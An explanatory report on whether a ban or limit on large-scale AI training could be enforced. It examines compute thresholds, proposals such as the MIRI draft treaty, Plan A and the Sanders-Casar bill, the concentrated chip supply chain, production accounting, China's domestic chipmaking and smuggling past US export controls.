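# Could a ban on large-scale AI training be enforced? Chips, data centres and the comparison with genetic engineering

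## What a limit on AI training would forbid, and why chips are the thing to control

A limit on AI training forbids making an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Researchers and politicians proposed several such limits in 2025 and 2026, mostly out of fear of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly every kind of mental work. Nobody can reliably tell whether a model will be dangerous before it exists, so these limits use computation as a rough proxy for danger. Developers know roughly how much computation a model will take before they train it, and models have tended to become more capable as that amount has grown.

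Computation is a practical stand-in because computation on this scale needs large numbers of specialised chips. These are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and supply with electricity. Whether a government could enforce the limit depends mostly on how well it can track the chips.

### Training runs and their size

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers have computers find these numbers by working through a large amount of text, images or other data and repeatedly making small adjustments to improve the outputs. This computation is called a training run. Developers usually follow the first long run with shorter ones, called post-training, that teach the model particular skills or behaviours. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty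 that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts all of these as training runs because they all change the weights.

Once a model is trained, its developer can copy it and run it for customers. Running a trained model is called inference. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a building full of busy chips does not prove that anyone is training a model there.

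The unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers, such as a multiplication. Large training runs take place on AI chips, processors built for AI work in data centres, which are buildings that house computers by the thousand along with their power supply and cooling. The usual reference chip is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Four quantities give the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

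A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do per second if it never had to wait. In practice, chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, so a reasonable working figure for their actual speed is 40% of the peak. An H100's peak is 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The model treaty uses that speed as its unit, the H100-equivalent, so that an inspector can add up chips of different makes.

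Take sixteen H100s. Together they manage 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4×10¹⁵ FLOP each second. Dividing 10²² by that speed gives about 1.6 million seconds, which is 18 days. The same sum for other cases gives these times:

| H100 chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9½ months | 40 years |
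| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months |

Halving the number of chips doubles the training time, but few developers will wait five years for a model that rivals will have overtaken in one. To finish in three months, a violator would need about 320 H100s for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 3,200 for 10²⁵ and 160,000 for 5×10²⁶. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the chips for the three runs would cost roughly $10 million, $100 million and $5 billion, excluding the building and electricity. A low training threshold is therefore much harder for inspectors to enforce than a high one. At 10²⁴ FLOP they would have to find forty servers with eight chips each, while at 5×10²⁶ they would be looking for one of the largest industrial sites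 in the country, or several sites working together.

An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been there can also use the formula to calculate the largest training run the site could have completed, without seeing any of the work. The actual amount of training may be far lower, or zero, if the chips were used to serve customers.

### Three proposals

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the strictest of the three. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that forbids all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval and the coalition would monitor the training. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train freely. Existing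 models could stay in use, but the halt on larger ones might last for decades. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given ability.

The limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They cite estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model and that OpenAI used about 5×10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B. Both models were public in 2025. Repeating either training run would take about four or five times the compute the agreement allows.

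To enforce these limits, the MIRI draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* counts chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to share a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and move them into data centres that their owners have declared to the enforcing authority.

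As the table shows, an owner who stays within the 16-chip rule would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule largely enforces the main ban against anyone who does not hide extra chips. It does much less to enforce the lower thresholds. Sixteen chips pass 10²² FLOP, above which runs need approval, in under three weeks. The model treaty also bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and it counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Someone with sixteen H100s in an office could break the post-training ban in six months without coming under monitoring.

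Plan A, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let AI grow much further. The group is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, but it offers Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal, in which the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would prohibit the rapid gains that could come from AI systems doing AI research, delaying superintelligence from a few years away to about 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes rapid growth in the early 2030s, followed by a pause in the middle of the decade, once models match human geniuses, for research on making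 them safe.

Large training runs would continue under Plan A, at sites that both governments can watch. Chip makers would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check the sales. Chips already in use are harder to deal with, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of them. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments could trace the others through the sales records of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan requires declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99% of the world's AI computing power, when by the project's own account many of the essential verification systems do not yet exist.

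The third proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Developers would then need a charter from the department and, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would have to submit their plans before starting work.

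Only the pause limits computation. The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, and its wording has already changed. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the bill they introduced three weeks later covers AI that exceeds it in most. The bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), notes that the first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research. On that reading, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law the day it took effect.

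A ban on AI models with certain traits, such as the ability to automate research, could be enforced only after a model has been trained. Inspectors cannot identify such a trait from chip counts or electricity bills. Somebody has to test the model, and by then its owner can copy it. A limit on the computation used in training will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but an inspector can in principle apply it before the run has finished.

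The proposals also differ in geographic reach. The bill would bind people and companies under American law. For the rest of the world, it relies on export controls and on agreements that the new department and the State Department would seek together. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported. MIRI's draft and Plan A both start with an international agreement. No government backs either, and the week the bill was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

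### Why chips rather than data or methods

The modern case for governing AI through its hardware rests largely on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere. They argue that if a government wants to steer AI development, computing power is the best point at which to intervene. They credit Tim Hwang with raising the idea in 2018, but later proposals build on their version. They did not call for a ban, and they disagreed among themselves about which controls would be desirable at all.

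They start from what a developer needs to build a model, which, apart from skilled people, is data, algorithms (the methods and code for training) and computing power. Data and algorithms are information. One person's use of them takes nothing away from anyone else's, a copy costs almost nothing, and a new method can cross a border in a published paper or in somebody's head. The same is true of the finished model, which is a file. A government therefore has little means of keeping any of these from a particular user. Computing power comes from chips, and a chip can be in only one place at a time, so a government can keep it from a buyer by preventing its delivery.

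Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make computing power easier to govern. It is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in one big data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, so a seller or a government can stop someone from getting a physical chip. It is quantifiable, so an authority can set a threshold and check reports against it. And its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating several steps in designing and making AI chips.

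How strongly these properties support a ban depends on the ban's threshold. The claim that chips are detectable applies to installations of thousands and doesn't extend to sixteen chips in an office. As a safeguard, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls altogether, partly to protect privacy. The MIRI draft covers clusters as small as three servers, well below the scale at which the 2024 argument is strongest, so it needs other ways to find them, such as sales records and informants.

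Quantifiability also has limits. An inspector on site can easily count the chips, but the count gives only one term of the formula. Establishing what the chips were used for, and for how long, is a separate technical problem.

The paper names developments that could weaken the case for controlling chips. Better algorithms and faster hardware would let smaller operations build models with a given ability. Some specialised models might be dangerous even though they need little computation. Controls also give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a supply chain that the controllers can't reach. These points suggest that the advantage of controlling chips is largest for big general-purpose models and may shrink with time, but they don't show that data or algorithms would be easier to control.

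### What it means for a limit to be enforceable

A limit on AI training is enforceable if the authorities would probably find a violation in time to act, at a tolerable cost. It doesn't have to catch every violator, since no law does. People disagree about each part of this definition.

The more harm one missed violation could do, the more reliable detection has to be. If a single secret superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, a system that catches nine violators in ten is inadequate. The same system could satisfy someone who expects harm to grow gradually with the number and size of illegal models, because a nine-in-ten chance of being caught would deter most people.

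"In time" means within the breakout time, the interval between a decision to violate the limit and the forbidden result. Breakout may take years if the violator has to gather chips secretly and construct a building. But according to the table, a violator who already runs a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and 10²⁵ in three days. Passing a threshold is not the same as having a superintelligence, which might take many more runs and considerable research, but seven hours is too short for a council of states to meet and act. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving AI chips in existence may make the breakout time too short. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's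 models.

A limit has drawbacks beyond the cost of inspectors' salaries. Monitoring can expose trade secrets and private data, and it gives power to whoever does it. A limit also forbids some models that would have done only good. People who assign different odds to catastrophe will disagree about how much of this is tolerable, and measuring chips will not resolve their disagreement.

The answer also depends on who is breaking the rule. The easiest case is a company in a country whose government supports the limit. The company buys chips from sellers who keep records, signs contracts for electricity, and has employees who could report it. The government can demand documents and search buildings. The American bill, which directly reaches only this kind of violator, allows sentences of up to 20 years in prison.

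Unlike a company, a small state can turn inspectors away and declare a site a military secret. But it cannot make its own advanced AI chips, so the best chance of catching it is while foreign makers and dealers still have them. Stronger states can also put pressure on it.

A ban would be hardest to enforce against a great power, which for AI means the United States or China. Each already has a large stock of chips on its own soil and intelligence services practised at hiding things, and nobody can force either to admit an inspector. These two countries also matter most. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. They expect each government to assume that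 the other is hiding chips, whatever it declares, so their draft protects each side's right to gather evidence independently.

Friedman doubts that evidence is the main difficulty between such parties. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation if others can observe compliance, but Friedman thinks it cannot give the state a reason to stay in the agreement after the technology, the state's leaders or the balance of power has changed.

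## How AI chips are made and how few companies can make them

Nvidia designs the H100 and its successors but owns no chip factory. It pays other companies to print the circuits, make the memory, join the two together and build them into servers. Several of these steps have only one to three capable suppliers outside China. A government that could inspect a handful of factories would therefore know roughly how many new AI chips exist before anyone trained a model on them. China complicates this because it is building a second supply chain that foreign governments cannot inspect.

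### From design to server

A chip starts as a design, a set of files describing billions of tiny switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates each company's share of American AI chip output from its share of a scarce packaging process. It puts Nvidia at 63% in 2025, with Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel accounting for most of the rest. A newcomer with money and experienced engineers might need two or three years to design a chip. Google got its first AI chip into service about fifteen months after starting work on it, and in China, Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu all design their own. A limit would be hard to enforce at the design stage, because people can copy a design as easily as training data or code.

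The factory builds the circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a light-sensitive coating, chemicals and plasma carve the pattern into the surface, and the factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Light of a shorter wavelength draws finer patterns. EUV lithography is the finest method in use, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines for it. ASML has never shipped one to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can use them to get close to EUV results by exposing the same layer several times, but the work is slower and goes wrong more often.

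Lithography is probably the hardest step for a newcomer. ASML sold its first immersion machines in 2003, and IFP points out that TSMC did not start making 7-nanometre chips with later versions of them until 2018. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and lower numbers mean finer circuits.) Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took about as long, from a prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. A latecomer can copy some of this work but would probably still need more than a decade.

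TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all American-designed AI chips and took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China with comparable factories, which the industry calls fabs. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and took more than four years to start making chips there in volume. A new company would need far longer, because it would also have to learn to make chips with very few defects. Each wafer holds dozens of copies of the processor, called dies, and the yield is the share of them that work. One defect can ruin a die, so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% on an AI processor of 800 square millimetres.

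The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make it by thinning ordinary memory dies, stacking eight or more of them and connecting the layers vertically, so that data reaches the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies supply Nvidia with HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix sold more than half of the world's HBM in 2025. Entering the market can take many years. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was founded in 2016, but *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet.

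In advanced packaging, a company places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a silicon base with very fine wiring. IFP treats virtually all American AI chips as packaged with CoWoS, TSMC's version of this process. A newcomer could probably learn this step in a few years. Chinese firms such as JCET have packaged ordinary chips for customers worldwide for decades, and they can still buy most of the equipment for the newer methods.

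The last step is server assembly. Foxconn estimates its own share of the AI server market at about 40%, and its competitors include Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Super Micro. Another electronics manufacturer could enter within a year or two. Until this point the chips pass through a few very large plants, but after assembly they go to thousands of buyers, so an accurate count has to be made before they are shipped.

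### Counting the output

Inspectors could track AI chips the way nuclear inspectors track uranium, by recording what enters a plant, what leaves it and what remains inside, and investigating any difference. This method suits AI chips fairly well because separate companies make the components, and each chip uses them in fixed proportions. An H100 contains one processor die and five working memory stacks, so the number of H100s made cannot exceed the number of good dies or a fifth of the number of stacks. If TSMC's records, the memory makers' shipments and the packaging plant's output don't match, someone has made a mistake or is hiding something.

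Suppose someone evading a ban wants 100,000 H100s, enough on paper to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. Each H100 die measures 814 square millimetres. A wafer's area is about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to 87 dies, but rectangular dies leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer, and a standard correction reduces the count to about 63. IFP thinks 60 to 80% of the dies for Nvidia's current chips work. At 70%, each wafer gives 44 good dies, so they would need about 2,300 wafers, or between 2,000 and 2,650 across IFP's range. The packaging plant would also have to lose track of 100,000 finished packages, and the memory makers of half a million memory stacks.

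Newer chips make the theft smaller. The B300, Nvidia's flagship of 2025, has two dies and eight memory stacks, and IFP's figures make it worth about 3.8 H100s. If its dies are about the same size and yield equally well, the two cases compare as follows:

| Missing items | As H100s | As B300s with the same computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 100,000 | 26,000 |
| Good processor dies | 100,000 | 53,000 |
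| Wafers at 70% yield | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| Memory stacks | 500,000 | 210,000 |

The chips and memory are worth a lot of money, but they are a small share of the industry's output. IFP expects American companies to produce the equivalent of 26 million H100s in 2026, and the missing chips equal 0.4% of that. The memory equals about 0.2% of what the market researcher TrendForce expects the world to ship.

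Yield is the weak point in the accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, nearly all with two large dies. At 44 good dies per wafer, these would take about 270,000 wafers. If the factory reported its yield as 69% when it was really 70%, about 170,000 good dies would be missing from the records, enough for some 320,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who counted only wafers would therefore miss a diversion three times the size of the one in the example. They would need the test result for each die, and they would have to count the rejects before they were destroyed. Manufacturers already test dies before packaging, so most of the data should exist.

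The memory count is a useful second check because a cheat would have to corrupt another company, usually in another country. So far the count has had gaps. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much they smuggled in afterwards from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, but it calls the result highly speculative. Under a treaty, the memory makers' shipment records would replace these estimates.

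The largest known failure concerned a customer's identity rather than the number of chips. IFP reports that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through 2024 despite American export controls. That was enough for about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, eleven times the amount in the example. Epoch AI says Huawei ordered through an intermediary and paid about $500 million for the wafers. TSMC made the dies to order and presumably had an exact record of them, but it was wrong about who the customer was. A production count therefore has to trace chips to buyers whose identity someone has verified, and the MIRI draft and Plan A would both need that check to work for TSMC's customers as well as Nvidia's.

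### China's own supply chain

China has companies for every step. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, SMIC manufactures the processors, CXMT makes memory, and several experienced firms do the packaging. All but the packaging firms are well behind their foreign rivals.

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses DUV machines, mostly from ASML, and exposes layers repeatedly. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than 5-nanometre-class chips this decade. In 2025, IFP cited estimates that only 5 to 20% of Huawei's AI processors worked. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared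 with three months at TSMC.

SMIC has plenty of capacity. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave what it called a conservative forecast of 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also adding its own fabs, whose output could rival SMIC's, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The shortage is in memory, for which Huawei has relied largely on foreign stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled in 2024. Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026.

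How many chips China makes therefore depends partly on memory, and estimates for 2026 vary by a factor of nearly four. The best-known figures, from IFP in October 2025, are about 6.89 million B300-equivalents for American companies and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. For the American figure, IFP divided Nvidia's expected data-centre revenue for 2025 by average chip prices to get that year's output, then added the chips already installed. It assumed that this total stock would grow 2.3-fold in 2026 and divided the increase by Nvidia's 63% share to cover the other American designers. For Huawei, it converted two outside forecasts. The low one came from SemiAnalysis, which expected output to fall as manufacturing bottlenecks began to limit production. The high one came from Bloomberg, which reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips (carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to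 double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*).

These were forecasts for a year that had not begun, although David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a former official who favours tighter controls, was still giving them to a Senate committee in June 2026. Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher. It adds up every source of memory that Huawei could use and asks how many chips each would support:

| Memory source | Huawei chips in 2026 |
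|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI converts it to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 230,000 B300-equivalents on IFP's scale, which is 45% above the top of IFP's range. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia is also higher than IFP's, at 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei still makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia still has the share of American output that IFP assumed, Huawei's total is about 2.4% of the American total, close to IFP's upper figure. The two groups disagree more about how fast output is growing than about the size of the gap.

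The least certain figure is the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, at least as a count of domestic production. Downing reports that Huawei is shipping HBM without naming a source, so the memory could be Chinese, secretly imported or a mix of both. IFP noted in 2025 that every Ascend chip outsiders had taken apart contained foreign parts.

Epoch AI expects the gap to last. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, Huawei would make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. An optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12 to 18 million. Huawei may move faster than its published plans. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that the company had brought its next Ascend chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

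A 4% share makes Huawei a very small competitor to Nvidia, but it is a lot of computing power for a limit on training. On paper, Huawei's chips from 2026 could support five simultaneous three-month runs of 5×10²⁶ FLOP each. In practice they would achieve less, because half of them have slow memory and suit only part of the work of inference, and Huawei's software is immature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia. Even a tenth of the paper figure, though, would be far too much to ignore under the MIRI draft. Cutting China off from foreign chips would slow a Chinese violation but not prevent it, so enforcement would need Chinese consent to inspections or some other way to find the data centre.

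China is also trying to replace ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference before 2030. IFP cites an analyst who doubts that Chinese makers will win a meaningful share of the market for the older immersion machines within ten years.

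### Could anyone hide a fab?

The idea of controlling AI through chip factories is older than modern chatbots. In 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could slow the growth of computing power because it depended on so few factories. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern was mainly concerned with delaying brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software, but the argument applies to anything that needs many fast chips.

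A leading chip fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and Gwern expected rising costs to keep driving companies out of the industry. Around twenty manufacturers had made 130-nanometre chips, but only five made 22-nanometre ones. Splitting production among small workshops would not help companies evade a regulator, because chips are cheap only when a company makes enormous numbers of them. Fabs are also easily disrupted. In 2010 a voltage dip lasting less than a tenth of a second stopped a Toshiba memory plant and cut its output for the quarter by a fifth. Gwern thought terrorists could not exploit this and would be foolish to try, but that states had ample means to regulate or shut down a fab. He was almost certain that no state would ever bomb one to delay AI.

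Gwern also thought a competitive fab would be hard to hide because it is large, needs special construction and uses a lot of power and water. Illegal drug laboratories survive because they are small and simple, whereas illegal copies of electronics mostly come from legitimate factories that run unrecorded extra shifts.

Outside China, a secret advanced fab has become less plausible since 2012. Its owner would need EUV machines, and ASML knows where it has installed every one and sends engineers to maintain them. A plant using older machines would still have to buy them, along with many other specialised tools, from a small group of Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers. A small country could not buy all this equipment without several of those suppliers noticing.

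Outsiders have found China's chip fabs more easily than they have learned what happens inside them. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) refers to dozens of fabs that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei, yet in late 2025 IFP could not rule out that China had never made Huawei's AI processors in volume. The EUV prototype is a more worrying case for an inspector. It filled most of a factory floor and, according to Reuters, was completed in early 2025, but China kept it out of the news for most of a year. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner. Still, one machine in a laboratory is much easier to hide than a production line with its suppliers and workforce.

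An extra shift at a known fab is the more plausible way to cheat. Producing the same 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 200,000 of Huawei's current chips, each of which has about half the power of an H100. Each chip contains two dies of roughly 400 square millimetres, so SMIC would need about 400,000 working dies. About 143 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 30% of them work, SMIC would have to process about 9,300 wafers, which is less than five days of its forecast capacity for 2026, and satellites could not distinguish that from normal operation.

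The memory would be harder to explain. Huawei's version with HBM needs four stacks per chip, or 800,000 in all, more than a third of the 2.2 million that SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. But Huawei already sells a version with the low-power memory that phone makers buy in bulk, and a cheat willing to accept slower chips could use that. A treaty that relied on production accounts would need inspectors, or at least trustworthy machine records, inside Chinese fabs and packaging plants. It would also have to begin before CXMT expands so much that 800,000 stacks would no longer stand out.

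### Would the producing countries agree?

In 2012, readers of Gwern's essay objected that even if a government might be physically able to hold back chipmaking, the countries that make chips would never agree to it. Any country that carried on would gain an advantage over those that stopped, and they argued that the same incentive had weakened efforts to limit carbon emissions. They thought China would probably press ahead alone, and that threats against Taiwan could drive Taiwan to seek Beijing's protection. Gwern had compared fabs with nuclear weapons, which spread to far fewer countries than most people expected in the 1940s. The critics replied that the nuclear treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and gave them good reason to keep others out, whereas a freeze on better chips would disadvantage every country that signed. Gwern answered that China might need decades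 to catch up without foreign suppliers. The essay describes China's participation as a remote possibility.

Gwern was right that chipmaking is concentrated, and it is now more concentrated than the essay described. One company sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and another uses them to make nearly all American AI processors. Gwern was also right that governments could use this concentration. Feith calls EUV lithography the clearest success of export controls, and credits American and Dutch coordination since 2019 with keeping China from making the most advanced chips at scale. The controls have worked mostly by restricting the machines used in fabs, which Gwern wrote little about.

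As the critics predicted, no chipmaking country has agreed to limit its own production for safety. The United States and its allies have used their control over chipmaking to hold back China while expanding their own output as fast as they can, much as the critics said the nuclear powers had done. The critics also correctly predicted smuggling. It is still unknown how long China would need to make advanced chips by itself, because SMIC has had foreign DUV machines throughout. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, rather than decades, though the gap in quantity is far wider.

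Chip-producing countries would give up less under a limit on training than under Gwern's plan, because they could keep making and selling faster chips as long as they counted them and refused buyers who would not accept monitoring. The 2026 quarrel over ASML suggests that even this much cooperation would be hard to arrange among close allies.

The dispute is over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. According to Feith, the legal basis is that foreign machines rely on American technology. For ASML, the bill would extend restrictions from EUV to more of the DUV machines that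 SMIC depends on, and would stop ASML from maintaining those it has already sold. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The Dutch government objects chiefly to another country setting its export rules. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions in the US bill went much too far and could end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). According to Reuters, cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), the Netherlands was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill and would consider countermeasures if it passed. Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but it is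 uncertain whether it will pass.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so he has an interest in making that argument. Feith replies that China was set on self-reliance long before the controls, and that it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American restrictions to push it. Both could be right over different periods, since a ban on servicing would hurt SMIC soon, while Chinese replacements for the machines would take years. However, an international limit on training might have to last for decades, and a second source of lithography machines would seriously weaken it. ASML's engineers also see the inside of Chinese fabs when they maintain the machines there. The bill would end this kind of access, which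 a treaty's inspectors would want.

The MATCH Act is about competition with China, and nothing in the dispute would restrict an American developer. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed something closer to a safety measure in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant in 2026. They would let ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven (2026) shared their worries in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, but replied that only international agreements could meaningfully limit AI. The Netherlands could deny Musk new machines if it were willing to face the American response, but it could not easily stop fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States from making chips for him with the machines they already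 have.

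## How many chips have been smuggled past export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China while letting Nvidia sell them almost everywhere else. These export controls are the only large test so far of whether a government can deny AI chips to buyers who badly want them. The most detailed estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock. The true figure could be less than half or more than double that, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

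### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls. Its first rules covered chips above certain performance limits, so Nvidia sold China two models that stayed under them, the A800 and H800. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that these chips performed only 10 to 30% below the versions available elsewhere. DeepSeek used H800s to develop R1, a model about four times over the MIRI draft's limit. BIS banned both chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before BIS required a licence for it in April 2025. The United States relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

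Nvidia could design around the early rules because they set limits for each chip. A training threshold applies to total computing power, so a violator who used slower chips would need more of them but would still exceed it.

US rules for the rest of the world changed just as often. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with several tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally repealed most of it only in November 2026, as part of an interim final rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

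Under the November rule, which took effect on the 19th, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Such rentals had generally been legal, so estimates of smuggling leave them out.

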